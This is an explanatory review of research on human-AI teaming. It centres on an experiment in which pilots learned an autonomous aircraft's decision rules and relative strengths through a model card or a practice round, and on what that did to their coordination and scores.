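# What People Need to Know About an AI Teammate: Its Decision Rules, Its Relative Strengths and Human-AI Coordination

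## What can a person know about an AI teammate, and why would it help?

In human-AI teaming, one or more people and one or more artificial intelligence (AI) agents work toward shared objectives, each depending on what the others do (Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues, 2026, *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*). Researchers have studied such teams in aviation, military operations, emergency response, healthcare and video games. Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, counted 104 peer-reviewed empirical studies published between 2015 and 2025.

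A person joining an AI teammate could learn many facts about it, including how it picks its next action, what it is good at, how confident it is and how its engineers built it. Nobody can absorb or use all of them under time pressure. Some may improve coordination, meaning how well the teammates' actions fit together, while others take up attention and help little.

### Advising and acting

Many AI systems only advise. For example, a program marks a suspicious patch on a scan, and a doctor accepts or rejects the suggestion. An AI teammate, or agent, takes its own actions in a task it shares with a person. The operator is the person who works with the agent and can usually direct it. Gonzalez and colleagues place these two kinds of AI on a spectrum from static tools, whose recommendations people may ignore, to partners that adapt to what people do.

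Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, illustrate the difference with a pilot who sets an autopilot's heading and altitude and relies on it without worry. They suggest that the same pilot would be very reluctant to fly a dangerous mission with an autonomous drone in place of a trusted wingman. The pilot's life depends on both machines, but the autopilot performs a narrow function that the pilot can easily check, while the drone makes choices that the pilot cannot fully foresee or supervise.

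Much of the research on explaining AI to people concerns systems that give advice. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a long review written for a US defence research programme, focuses on cases where an AI reaches a conclusion and someone then has to explain it to the user. There are good reasons to doubt that findings from such cases apply to an agent. A person who receives a recommendation only has to decide whether it is right, and can do so before anything happens. An agent has often started acting before the operator notices, and the operator has their own job to do in the meantime. The operator needs to know where the agent will go next and whether it will duplicate their work or leave a gap, so that they can redirect the agent, restrict it, or leave it alone and change their own plan. An explanation that helps a doctor catch a wrong diagnosis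 may be of no use to a pilot who needs to know where another aircraft will be in thirty seconds.

### Kinds of information

In *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025) built a game at Georgia Tech to find out which knowledge about an agent helps people coordinate with it. In outline, a pilot flies one aircraft and can send commands to a second, autonomous one while both search the same area for hostile sites. Either aircraft can tell from a distance whether a site is hostile, but to identify the site's weapon it has to fly within the weapon's range, where it may take damage. The table sorts what the pilot might learn about the agent; the entries for confidence and overall accuracy are invented.

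| Kind of information | Question it answers | Example from the search |
|---|---|---|
| Decision information | How does the AI choose what to do? | It flies to the nearest unidentified site, unless another part of the map holds many more |
| Relative strengths | Where does it do better or worse than this pilot? | Its aircraft withstands weapon fire better than the pilot's |
| Current state and intent | What is it doing now, and what comes next? | It has taken damage and is heading north-east |
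| Confidence | How sure is it about this case? | It puts the chance that a site is hostile at 60 per cent |
| Overall accuracy | How often is it right on average? | It classifies 82 per cent of sites correctly |
| Technical construction | What sort of program is it? | It follows hand-written rules and has no trained neural network |

Some of these are easy to confuse. Decision information is general and lasting, while intent concerns one moment. A pilot who knows the rule and can see the map can work out the intent, even after the map changes. With only an arrow on a display, the pilot knows where the aircraft is going until the arrow moves. Technical construction can also be mistaken for decision information, but a person can know that an AI follows rules without knowing what those rules are.

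The difference between overall accuracy and relative strengths matters more. Suppose there are 100 sites, 50 on the coast and 50 in forest. The AI would classify 48 of the coastal sites and 34 of the forest sites correctly, or 82 in all. The pilot would get 38 and 42, or 80 in all. Someone who knows only the totals would conclude that the two are about equally good, or would hand everything to the AI. Someone who knows the breakdown would give the AI the coastal sites, keep the forest sites, and expect 90 correct. Relative strengths depend on the pilot as well as the AI, so a colleague who was poor at forest sites would need a different split with the same AI.

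*Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by an expert committee of the US National Academies, lists an AI's status, goals, assignments, confidence and projected actions among the things people may need to know, as well as the validity of the data it is using. Most of these describe the current situation and belong on a display. Decision information and relative strengths change slowly enough for an operator to learn them beforehand.

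### Two routes from knowing to coordinating

Decision information could help the operator predict and steer the AI. If the pilot knows that the other aircraft always flies to the nearest unidentified site, the pilot can leave that site to it and fly to one farther away. The pilot can also foresee that the aircraft will spend the next minute on scattered sites in the south unless redirected, and intervene by ordering it north. For the order to work as intended, the pilot has to know how the AI carries out orders, such as whether it will stop at every site along the way.

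Mueller and colleagues describe older work on coordination that gives this route some theoretical support. According to this work, teammates must be "interpredictable", meaning each can anticipate the other, and a machine must be predictable, be directable, and signal its status and intentions to be a team player. These are design principles, and an AI could satisfy them just by behaving in an obvious way, even if its operator never read a description of its rules.

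Knowing an AI teammate's relative strengths could help the operator divide the work. A pilot who learns that the other aircraft is tougher can send it to identify weapons and stay at a safe distance to classify sites. The pilot doesn't need to know how the AI plans a path, but does need the authority to assign jobs and a task with separable parts. If every site needed both aircraft at once, knowing that one was tougher would be of little use.

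Bowers and colleagues found both routes in what participants told them after the game. In practice the two overlap, since a pilot who wants the tougher aircraft to take the dangerous job still has to predict what it will do when ordered to.

### Mental models and situation awareness

Psychologists call a person's working idea of how something behaves a mental model. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022), a review of the theory, describes mental models as long-lasting knowledge that people use to describe, explain and predict the world. They are simplified and often partly wrong. In one of the review's examples, a calculator user presses the clear key many more times than necessary, which works even though the idea behind it is mistaken. Likewise, a pilot's mental model of an AI can leave out how the aircraft computes a turn, as long as the pilot can use it to predict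 correctly where the aircraft will go.

Team members have a shared mental model when they hold compatible ideas about their work and one another. These ideas are usually divided into four kinds of knowledge. Knowledge of the task covers what the team has to do, such as finding and identifying sites. Knowledge of equipment covers how the tools work, including the range of each sensor. Knowledge of teammates covers their habits, skills and weaknesses, and knowledge of the team's interaction covers who does what and who passes information to whom. An autonomous aircraft is both equipment and a teammate, so a pilot might master the equipment knowledge, such as its sensor range, but know nothing about it as a teammate, such as how it chooses sites.

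Two people can sometimes coordinate just by expecting the same thing. When they meet in a corridor, they can pass on the right or the left, as long as they both expect the same side. An AI with fixed behaviour can't adapt to its operator, so, as the review points out, there is a correct set of expectations and the operator has to learn it. Studies of such an AI should therefore measure how accurate the operator's mental model is.

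Situation awareness is knowledge of what is going on at a given moment. Mica Endsley, who introduced the concept, divides it into three levels: (1) perceiving the elements of a situation, (2) understanding what they mean, and (3) projecting what will happen next. A pilot who notices the other aircraft turning has reached level 1. Realising that it is turning toward a cluster of weapons is level 2, and foreseeing that it will not survive a second hit is level 3. Situation awareness has to be rebuilt continually, but a mental model lasts from one mission to the next and supplies the expectations that make level 3 possible.

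The best-known way to measure situation awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. The experimenter freezes a simulation at unpredictable moments and asks the participant what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. *Measuring Situation Awareness*, a survey of earlier reviews, explains that researchers then compare the answers with those of experts who have full knowledge of the situation. Other methods ask one question at a time while the task continues and also record response times. SAGAT's value depends on the questions. Bowers and colleagues paused their game every minute to ask, among other things, where each aircraft was and how much damage it had taken. A pilot could answer these level 1 questions correctly without knowing where the AI was going next.

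Better awareness does not reliably mean better results, either. A meta-analysis by Bakdash (2021) and five co-authors pooled 678 measurements from 77 papers. The average correlation between situation awareness and performance was 0.26, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, and the plausible range for a single measurement ran from −0.15 to 0.60. The National Academies committee is more positive, citing a synthesis by Endsley that found 47 studies in which awareness predicted performance. But that count doesn't show how large the effect is, and Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, had already criticised an Endsley synthesis for selecting results by statistical significance, which inflates the apparent link. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness (2026)*, which pooled 87 studies, also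 found a positive association, which it called moderate. The link still seems too weak for a SAGAT score to stand in for a team's results.

### What research on human teams found

The case for telling operators about their AI teammates relies heavily on research about people. *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork* (Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues, 2017) pooled studies of "team cognition", a family of measures that includes shared mental models and knowledge of which member knows what. The pooled correlation with performance, based on 107 correlations from 7,775 teams, was 0.35 after correction for imprecise measurement, which corresponds to about an eighth of the variation in performance between teams. The correlation was 0.39 for measures of the shared-mental-model type and 0.29 for knowledge of who knows what. An earlier version of the analysis, with about half as many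 studies, ranked these two types in the opposite order, so their order is less certain than the overall figure.

These are correlations, and teams that work well together may come to understand one another as a result. Niler, Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues (2021), in *Conditioning team cognition*, note that earlier work found a stronger relation in non-experimental studies than in experiments, which is some reason to suspect that part of it is not causal. Their own analysis again found an average correlation of 0.35, ranging from 0.22 to 0.42 across types of team. They conclude that shared understanding matters most where a team has few substitutes for it, such as clear lines of authority. It is hard to say how much it would matter for a pilot and an autonomous aircraft. The pilot gives the orders, which should make mutual understanding less important, but the pilot also cannot count on the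 common background that many human teams rely on.

That missing background is the main obstacle to applying the human findings to AI. People start with a rough understanding of how other people think. A human wingman can see that the pilot is about to reach a site and will usually go elsewhere, and both expect this without a briefing. An AI that flies to the nearest unidentified site will go there anyway, unless its designers made it take the pilot's course into account. Bowers and colleagues argue that human-AI teams lack this common ground, so an explicit understanding of how the AI decides may be useful. The National Academies committee adds that people and AI systems draw on different sensors and probably interpret the input quite differently.

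The argument is plausible, and it suggests that explicit information could help more with an AI than with a human colleague, who needs less explaining. But it is equally possible that people cannot use such information without the intuitions they have about other people. According to *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams*, as of 2022 no one had quantitatively linked any version of the shared-mental-model idea for people and AI to better team performance. The evidence from human teams is a reason to run experiments with AI teammates, but it isn't enough to predict the results.

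### Three yardsticks

Claims that information "helps" rest on three sorts of evidence, which often come apart.

People's own accounts of what helped them are the easiest evidence to collect. Interviews can reveal uses for a fact about the AI that no experimenter had thought of, and people are the best available source on what confused them. They are less reliable about what caused their behaviour. Asking people whether it was useful to know the AI's priorities may also lead them to believe that it was.

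Logs of the task, such as how often the pilot issued commands or which aircraft identified the weapons, can show that knowing a fact about the AI changed people's behaviour, but not that the change was for the better. Lyons and colleagues cite an experiment in which compliance doubled when participants could see why a route planner recommended diverting a drone, but whether that was good for the mission depends on how often the planner was right.

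The team's results are the measure most people care about and the hardest to improve. Testing whether information about the AI improves them requires comparing a team that has the information with a similar team that does not. This is a lower bar than what Gonzalez and colleagues call complementarity, where people and AI together outperform either alone. They describe the evidence for complementarity as mixed. Results also depend on what the task rewards. If the pilot learns that the other aircraft is tougher and sends it to identify weapons, the team's score will rise only if identifying them earns more points than the team loses from damage.

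## What did the most direct experiment find?

Bowers and colleagues collected all three sorts of evidence from the same 60 people: interviews, a log of what each pilot and agent did, and the points each team scored. In the interviews, participants singled out the agent's decision processes and relative strengths as useful to know about. Those who had read about the agent or practised with it ordered it to do the dangerous work sooner than the rest. But their teams scored almost the same on average as teams whose pilots had no preparation.

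### The game and the agent

The search game grew out of an earlier flight-simulator study in the same laboratory. In *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*, Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues seated 28 people in a mock aircraft cabin to classify ships off a coast while an automated pilot flew. One version of the pilot followed a fixed search pattern, and the participant had to steer it around armed ships. The other kept out of weapons range by itself. When there were many ships, the aircraft took less damage with the second version, but missions lasted longer. Participants still disliked the system's lack of transparency and its slow response to their commands. Two participants who knew little about AI thought its movements were suggestions or deliberate steps toward its own goals. In a few runs, the avoidance software failed to find a safe path and flew into weapons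 range without warning, and the aircraft was damaged if the participant did not reroute it.

Those participants could have used both kinds of facts. Two people would not have searched for hidden messages if they had known how the automated pilot chose its route, and the others would have known when to watch it if they had known it could fail where weapon ranges overlapped. But in that study the machine always flew and the person always classified. In the newer game the person also flies, so there is a choice about who does what.

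In the newer game, the pilot and the agent have four minutes per round to classify every site on the map and identify the weapons at the hostile ones. The agent's aircraft withstands more damage than the pilot's. This matters only for identifying weapons, since either aircraft can classify sites from a safe distance.

The agent follows rules that its designers wrote by hand. The pilot, who is also flying their own aircraft, can direct it in three modes. In Auto mode, the agent decides where to go. In Priorities mode, the pilot tells it what to concentrate on, for instance weapons rather than unclassified sites, and the agent works out the details. In Override mode, the pilot places waypoints, which are points on the map that the agent must fly to.

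Because the experiment used a rule-based agent, its findings may not extend to agents whose decisions are harder to explain. The agent's behaviour is fixed, and someone who has the rules can describe them fully and correctly in a few pages. Engineers who had trained a neural network to play the same game could report what it tends to do, but they would struggle to write down how it decides.

### Three ways to prepare

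Bowers and colleagues put 20 people in each of three groups. The first group read a six-page model card, a document on an AI system's design, uses, strengths and limits. The card explained how the agent made its decisions, including two formulas for its priorities, and how the agent compared with the pilot. The second group instead played a practice round alongside the agent. The third, the control group, did neither.

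Everyone then played four rounds, with pauses for the situation-awareness questions described earlier. Participants also took a three-question quiz on how the agent worked and completed the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire on which people rate aspects of their workload, such as effort and frustration. The researchers then conducted interviews.

Reading and practice can each be compared cleanly with no preparation, but neither comparison can separate the effect of learning the agent's rules from the effect of learning how tough it is. The six pages people read covered both, and a practice round lets a person pick up either or both.

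### What participants called useful

Bowers and colleagues based their finding about which facts matter most on the interviews, counting how many participants described each kind of information as useful.

| Information called useful | Document readers (20) | Everyone else (40) | All (60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's decision processes | 7 (35%) | 16 (40%) | 23 (38%) |
| Its strengths and weaknesses | 9 (45%) | 4 (10%) | 13 (22%) |

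Participants wanted to know the agent's decision rules so they could predict what it would do, and its relative strengths so they could divide the work. These reasons matched the two routes to coordination described earlier.

The counts are modest, since at least 24 of the 60 participants mentioned neither kind of information. When Bowers and colleagues call these the most valuable facts about the agent, they mean the ones that came up most in conversation, which may not be the ones that helped people most. "Useful" also meant different things across the groups. Participants who had read the agent's decision rules and called them useful were judging information they had been given, while those in the other two groups were describing either what they had worked out during play or what they wished they had known.

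Readers and non-readers mentioned decision processes about equally often, but readers were more than four times as likely to mention strengths and weaknesses. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a probability of about six in a thousand that a gap at least this large would arise by chance. That probability somewhat overstates the strength of the evidence, because the gap stands out only after one has seen the counts.

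This may suggest, though the experiment did not test it, that people can work out an agent's habits by watching it but seldom discover its relative strengths on their own. A pilot who glances at the map sees the agent's aircraft turn toward one site rather than another dozens of times in a round, and each turn is evidence of its habits. But the pilot can compare the two aircraft's toughness only after both have taken fire, and only by keeping track of the damage to each. A cautious pilot might never get to make that comparison. If so, a briefing on relative strengths would teach operators something they would otherwise learn slowly, while a briefing on decision rules would partly repeat what they are about to see.

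Another possible explanation is that the document made readers more likely to think of strengths and weaknesses when interviewed. Non-readers could have noticed that the agent's aircraft was tougher without mentioning it. The control group's behaviour gives this some support, because its members also began sending the agent after weapons in the later rounds. But they could have done so without discovering its toughness, since the scoring rewarded pilots for keeping their own aircraft undamaged, which gave any pilot a reason to let the agent take the hits. The inference remains plausible but unproven, and a few direct questions after each round, such as which aircraft could survive more hits, would do much to settle it.

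Most participants found the two priority formulas in the decision information too complex to use during play. Eight of the 20 readers said they needed one or two rounds, or four to eight minutes of a sixteen-minute game, before they could apply what they had read. So when readers wanted to know how the agent decides, they probably wanted a rough rule they could apply at a glance, and nothing in the interviews suggests that anyone wanted to do calculations.

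The groups also talked about the agent differently. Asked how it worked, eight readers repeatedly referred to its internal processes as the source of its actions, compared with four people in the other groups. Fifteen of those who had practised spoke mostly about its behaviour, compared with 11 people in the control group and 8 readers. Four people in the control group treated the agent as a black box and described its role only in general terms, as did one person in each of the other groups. Reading and practice evidently changed how people thought about the agent in different ways.

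### What they did differently

The logs showed the clearest effect on who took the risks. Both prepared groups were more likely than the control group to order the agent to identify weapons (p = 0.021) and less likely to order it to classify sites (p = 0.0007). A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the groups did not really differ, so the second result in particular would be very surprising if it were due to chance. The pattern was strongest among readers, who tended to classify sites themselves and leave the weapons entirely to the agent.

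The evidence on outcomes is a little weaker than the evidence on orders. The agent identified a larger share of the weapons in the readers' teams, but over all four rounds that difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.115). The difference was clearer in the first two rounds (p = 0.02). In the last two, the groups converged as control participants adopted the same strategy on their own.

The preparation thus gave people a head start of about two rounds, or eight minutes of play. How much that matters depends on the task. Someone who will work with the same agent for months loses almost nothing by finding the strategy through trial and error, but those eight minutes may matter a lot on a first mission where an early mistake could destroy an aircraft. The experiment was closer to the first case, because participants could try something, lose points and begin again.

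All three groups preferred Priorities mode, using it for more than 70 per cent of the playing time. Readers used Override more than the others (p = 0.031) and Auto less (p = 0.025), while those who had practised used Auto more, especially in the first two rounds (p = 0.014). The interviews suggest why. Many people had tried Auto in the practice round, and eight of them said it was effective, compared with only two people in the other groups. Six readers and controls said they had hesitated to use Auto because they did not understand it and would not risk experimenting in rounds that counted.

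Readers were among the hesitant, which is odd because they had the agent's rules in writing. Apparently, knowing how an agent decides does not always make people confident enough to let it decide. A reader may understand each rule and still be unable to picture how the agent will behave over four minutes when it follows them all. In later rounds, both prepared groups used Auto less and Priorities and Override more, while the control group's use of the modes did not change. Those who had practised used Auto the most at first and then reduced their use the most. They seem to have tried letting the agent decide for itself and then chosen to give it more direction.

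Some of these results deserve more confidence than others. Bowers and colleagues applied a significance threshold of 0.05 to each of about fifteen tests, so one false positive would not be surprising. Under a strict but common correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, only the fall in orders to classify sites would remain significant. The shift of dangerous work to the agent is probably real, because it also fits the other measures and the interviews. The differences in the use of Auto and Override are better treated as leads for a larger study.

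Preparation did not change how pilots divided the search. In every group, most split the map in half, searched one half themselves and sent the agent to the other. A minority kept the two aircraft close together, which tended to produce low scores. Splitting the map requires no knowledge of how the agent makes decisions or how tough it is. It also removes much of the need to predict the agent, because two aircraft in separate halves rarely get in each other's way. Information about the agent's decision rules might have been more useful in a game where the teammates had to share space.

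Seven participants steered the agent with a constant stream of waypoints and neglected their own aircraft. As a result, many of them became overwhelmed, took heavy damage or failed a round. Similarly, a few participants in the flight-simulator study continually overrode the automated pilot's search pattern because they wanted to choose their own. Bowers and colleagues left the cause open and proposed personality as a subject for later work. Giving people more information about the agent may not prevent such behaviour. If the readers' greater use of Override is a real effect, learning how an agent works can also encourage people to correct it.

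### Why the scores barely moved

The table gives the average scores, along with the results of the quiz on how the agent worked.

| | Control | Document | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 1275 | 1287 | 1295 |
| Standard deviation | 236 | 140 | 253 |
| Quiz score, out of 3 | 1.50 | 1.85 | 1.84 |
| Question 1 correct | 45% | 60% | 47% |
| Question 2 correct | 75% | 80% | 89% |
| Question 3 correct | 30% | 45% | 47% |

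Readers beat the control group by 12 points and the practice group beat it by 20, but the standard deviations, the usual measure of spread, were between 140 and 253. Bowers and colleagues took this as refuting their hypothesis about performance, which is a stronger conclusion than the results support. If the standard deviations describe the spread between participants, the plausible effect of reading ranges from about 110 points worse to about 140 better, and that of practice from about 140 worse to about 180 better. With groups of 20, the experiment had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was roughly 180 points (a seventh of the average score) or more. The results therefore make a dramatic benefit unlikely but give little evidence for or against a moderate one.

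Two smaller patterns suggest that reading may have had some effect. The readers' scores varied less than the others', and they rose more steadily from round to round, so that the readers had the highest average of the three groups in the fourth round. The difference in spread was not significant (p = 0.184), but it has a credible explanation. Pilots who left all the danger to the agent protected their own aircraft but could hardly ever earn the bonus for finishing early. A lead in one round out of four is easy to find by chance once the data are in.

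The sample size may matter less than how little commands could help. Some participants never sent the agent an order in four rounds, others directed it point by point, and the degree of control had no significant effect on the team's score. Redirecting the agent is one of the main ways an operator could use decision information, but in this game it seems to have added few points on average, and it greatly lowered the scores of the seven micromanagers. The same six pages might be much more useful in a task where an undirected agent did badly.

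### What people understood, and what it cost them

Both prepared groups did somewhat better on the quiz than the control group, but the differences were well within the range of chance (p = 0.37). This is disappointing for a document meant mainly to explain the agent. Its readers answered less than two-thirds of the questions correctly, and fewer than half of them got the third question right. Those who had only practised did just as well overall. However, the quiz was a crude measure because it had only three questions, so one lucky guess could raise a person's score by a third of the scale.

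The results for individual questions refine the earlier inference about habits, suggesting that watching teaches people how an agent moves more readily than how it chooses its targets. People who had practised did best on how the agent planned its path. Of the 19 whose answers appear in the results, 17 got this right, as did three-quarters of the control group, who had no preparation. The practice group did much worse on how the agent selected its targets. An aircraft's path is visible on the map, but the reason it chose one site over another depends on sites it did not visit and on how its rules weigh distance against other factors.

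Bowers and colleagues expected experience with AI or machine learning to help on the quiz. It may have helped in the control group, where participants with experience averaged 1.69 and those without averaged 1.14 (p = 0.11). In the two prepared groups, those with experience did worse, averaging 1.45 against 2.11. Bowers and colleagues suggest that experienced people brought assumptions about how rule-based programs usually behave that did not always fit this one. That could explain why newcomers gained more from preparation, since they had less to unlearn, but not why the same assumptions did no harm in the control group. The control group's averages fit a split of 13 experienced people and 7 newcomers, so a couple of different answers could have changed the result.

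Newcomers had their own misconceptions. Some assumed that every machine-learning system keeps learning while in use. This agent did not, but a pilot who believed that could expect it to learn their preferences over the four rounds. People with AI experience wanted more technical information about the agent than the others did. They ordered it to identify weapons 25 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for people without experience, though that difference too may be chance (p = 0.192). Wanting more technical detail did not go along with understanding this agent better, so it would be a mistake to let the most technically minded users decide what every operator should read.

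Situation awareness was similar in all three groups. That is weak evidence about whether preparation helped anyone foresee the agent's next move, since many of the questions tested only level 1 awareness. The difference was larger in the flight-simulator study, which changed the agent itself. With many ships on the map, 70.3 per cent of participants passed the awareness question when the automated pilot flew a fixed pattern, and 44.4 per cent passed when it avoided weapons by itself. But Agbeyibor and colleagues asked a different question in each condition, and recalling how many red ships appeared may be easier than recalling which quarter of the map was emptiest.

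Participants who had practised reported significantly more effort (p = 0.016) and frustration (p = 0.027) than the others, although their overall workload was only slightly higher (p = 0.12). Across the study, frustration was higher when either aircraft was damaged, when a round finished early, and when the pilot identified more weapons than the agent did. People who took on more of the danger were thus more frustrated. The practice group fits this pattern, since they were more willing than the readers to take risks and experiment. They may also just have been more tired, having played with the agent for longer.

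### Why the two kinds of information cannot be ranked

The interviews don't show whether decision information matters more than relative strengths. Overall, 23 people called decision information useful and 13 said the same of relative strengths. But among the readers, who were best placed to compare the two because they had received both, nine mentioned strengths and seven mentioned decisions, and a difference of two people in 20 is too small to settle the question.

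The behavioural results cannot separate the effect of knowing the agent's rules from the effect of knowing its strengths, because Bowers and colleagues gave every reader both in the same document. Readers tended to send the agent after weapons, apparently because they had learned that its aircraft was tougher, and one sentence saying so might have produced the whole change. But that sentence might have done little alone if readers were willing to act on it only because they understood how the agent would carry out the order. The same uncertainty applies to everything else the readers did, including their reluctance to use Auto.

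Separating the effects of the two kinds of information would take an experiment with four groups. One would read only about the agent's decision rules, another only about its relative strengths, a third about both and a fourth about neither. The texts would be equally long so that no group had more to read. With about 130 participants, researchers would have a good chance of detecting an average effect of half a standard deviation for either kind of information. Testing whether the two work better in combination would take considerably more participants. The study would also need to present the information in a form people can use during play, since a formula they can't use is a poor test of whether knowing how an agent decides helps.

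### What people want when they imagine a team

Beau Schelble and colleagues studied a related question in *Modeling Perceived Information Needs in Human-AI Teams* without putting anyone in a team. They used a factorial survey, in which participants respond to descriptions of imaginary situations whose details the researchers vary systematically. The descriptions involved an AI teammate that shared information in different ways. It might explain itself, back up its teammates, keep them aware of the situation, or add to the team's memory. Participants then rated their attitudes to the AI and how well they thought the team members would understand one another.

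Support for situation awareness and team memory had the strongest effects, ahead of explanations, the category closest to decision information. The two studies offered people different choices, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with the interviews about the search game, in which more people mentioned the agent's decision processes than its strengths. Pilots in the search game could already see where the agent was, so a display of its position would have added little, but they couldn't tell where it would go next. Someone imagining a team from a written description has no map to look at and may well put basic awareness first. None of the survey's four categories corresponds to relative strengths, so the survey doesn't show whether people want to know about those.

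Schelble and colleagues also found that much of the effect came through people's attitudes toward the AI. Using structural equation modelling, which estimates how far one variable's effect passes through another, they traced a path from the AI's sharing of information to warmer attitudes toward it, and from those attitudes to higher ratings of the team's shared understanding. They take this as a reason to foster trust and cohesion. It is also a reason to treat such ratings with caution, because a person who likes an AI teammate may credit the team with understanding it would not have in practice. In the search game, where a quiz tested people's understanding, readers spoke more about the agent's inner workings than the others did but scored no better than those who had only practised.

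A later experiment by Schelble, Mallick, Hauptman and McNeese measured team performance instead of relying on imagined teams. *Assessing Performance in Human-AI Teams* (Schelble, 2025) summarizes the experiment as showing that having an AI teammate join the team's strategy discussions improved both situation awareness and objective results, and that the benefits were stronger later in the team's life. The document in the search game, by contrast, had its clearest effect in the opening rounds. The two findings are compatible because a discussion between rounds can draw on what has just happened, while a document read beforehand can only supply what its writers knew in advance.

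## Does it help to know how the AI decides?

The results of the search game don't show how much it helped pilots to know the agent's rules. Older experiments on simple machines are more informative. Knowing how a machine works helps people if they can use the knowledge to work out what to do. Otherwise, learning it mostly just takes time. This suggests that a plain statement of an AI teammate's rules is more useful than an account of its internals. The experiments with AI agents broadly fit that conclusion, though most of them tested the effect of giving people reasons for single decisions, not general rules.

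### Five grades of decision information

"How the AI decides" could mean anything from a one-line statement of purpose to the program itself. Suppose the autonomous aircraft in the search game can fly to a single unidentified site 3 kilometres away or a group of five unidentified sites 8 kilometres away. The table shows how much each level of information would help a pilot predict which it will choose. The formula and the mechanism are invented.

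| Grade | What the pilot knows | What the pilot can predict |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | It tries to deal with every site before time runs out | It will go to one place or the other |
| Priorities | It puts weapons ahead of unclassified sites | Nothing more, unless only one of the places has a known weapon |
| Rule | It flies to the nearest unidentified site, unless another part of the map holds many more | Probably the group |
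| Formula | It divides the number of sites in a place by the distance and picks the highest result | The group, which scores 0.63 against 0.33 |
| Internal mechanism | Its program updates a list of sites twice a second and searches a grid for the shortest path | Something about the route, but not the destination |

With the rule, a pilot can usually predict where the aircraft will go, and the formula helps only in close cases. The aircraft would fly to the lone site if the distant group had two sites (0.25 against 0.33), but to the group if it had three (0.38 against 0.33). A pilot who knows only that the aircraft prefers places with "many more" sites could not tell these cases apart. But the pilot can usually wait a few seconds and see which way the aircraft turns, which is easier than doing division for every site on the map while flying. That may be why most participants in Bowers and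 colleagues' experiment had no use for the agent's two real formulas.

The mechanism is the most detailed grade of description but one of the least useful for this purpose. An engineer with enough time could derive every move from the formula in a complete account of the program, but the pilot has only seconds. An operator needs the simplest description that distinguishes the possibilities they have to choose between, and the right description depends on the job. A pilot who only wants the other aircraft to stay out of the northern half of the map may only need to know which area it covers. Someone flying close beside it needs to know the rule, and probably roughly how sharply it turns.

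### A control panel with and without its diagram

Kieras and Bovair (1983) pointed out in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device* that people have two strong and opposite intuitions about knowing how a machine works. One is that this knowledge must be valuable. The other is that it hardly matters, since almost everyone can use a telephone without knowing how the network connects a call.

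To find out when each intuition is right, Kieras and Bovair taught 40 people ten procedures for operating a panel with a power switch, a selector, two buttons and four indicator lights. The participants had to make one light flash, and eight procedures dealt with faults. Half learned the procedures by rote. The other half first studied a diagram and a short text that presented the panel as the controls of a weapon on the starship *Enterprise*. Power flowed from the ship through a booster into two accumulators, and the selector determined which accumulator fed the weapon. Both groups then had the same training.

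The people who had studied the diagram learned a procedure in 194 seconds on average, compared with 270 for the rote group, and carried out 80 per cent of the test trials correctly, compared with 67 per cent. Kieras and Bovair had deliberately put needless steps into some of the procedures. A week later, the diagram group skipped these steps 48 per cent of the time when it was possible, and the rote group 16 per cent. Nobody had taught the diagram group these shortcuts, so they must have worked them out, which suggests why they learned faster and were more accurate.

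In a second experiment, ten people had to work out the procedures themselves while thinking aloud. The five with the diagram found a working sequence in an average of 7.4 actions, when the minimum was seven. Of the five without it, four took an average of 26 actions to find a sequence that needs only five. They tried combinations from left to right, and some began to doubt the device or the experimenters ("It seems totally random"; "You might be tricking me"). The device followed the same fixed logic for both groups. Similarly, an operator may call an AI erratic because they have no rule for predicting what it will do.

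*A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model* (Kieras, 1984) separated the kinds of information that came with the diagram. Thirty people tried to work out how to operate the panel. Those who knew which control affected which part of the power's path needed 6.3 actions on average, whether or not they had also read the *Star Trek* story. Those who didn't know this needed 21.0. Within this second group, people who had read a text of similar length on the weapon's imaginary physics, with antimatter and rings of stored energy, and had passed a test on it needed 17.7 actions. People who had read nothing about how the device worked needed 24.3, but with only five people in each group, the difference could easily be chance. Learning the weapon's principles may have helped a little, but far less than learning how its parts were connected.

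Kieras and Bovair concluded that knowledge of how a device works can be useful even if it is shallow and incomplete, as long as the user can infer the right steps from it. They expected it to matter most when no practised procedure fits, as with an unfamiliar device, a fault, a new goal or a long gap since the last use. Unlike telephone callers, operators of AI teammates are often in that position, because changing situations keep presenting them with combinations they have not seen before.

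In the same experiments, learning the diagram added about six minutes to training overall, because people took 1,141 seconds to learn it and saved only about 760 seconds across the ten procedures. The diagram group also became overconfident in one respect. On more than three times as many trials as the rote group, they declared the device dead without pressing the firing button to check. They also did not always draw the inferences that the diagram allowed. In one situation, the lights showed that the main accumulator was working and the weapon itself had failed, so switching to the other accumulator was pointless. Four-fifths of the diagram group tried it anyway, out of a habit formed on the other faults.

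A control panel does nothing until someone touches it, so its user only has to work out their own next step. A pilot has to predict the other aircraft's next step before choosing their own, so it is even more important that the information is easy to apply. For an AI teammate, the equivalent of the wiring is a description of how the situation and the operator's orders determine its moves. Saying that it is a neural network trained by trial and error is more like explaining the physics of the starship's weapon.

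### Plans, reasons and projections

In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues, who work on military robots, introduced the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model, which sorts what an agent can show its operator into three levels. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review of experiments that used the model, describes level 1 as the agent's current state, goals and plans, level 2 as its reasoning, including the constraints it considers, and level 3 as its projections, including the likelihood of success and any uncertainty. These follow Endsley's three levels of situation awareness (perception, comprehension and projection), but a designer can in principle show any one level of the model without the others.

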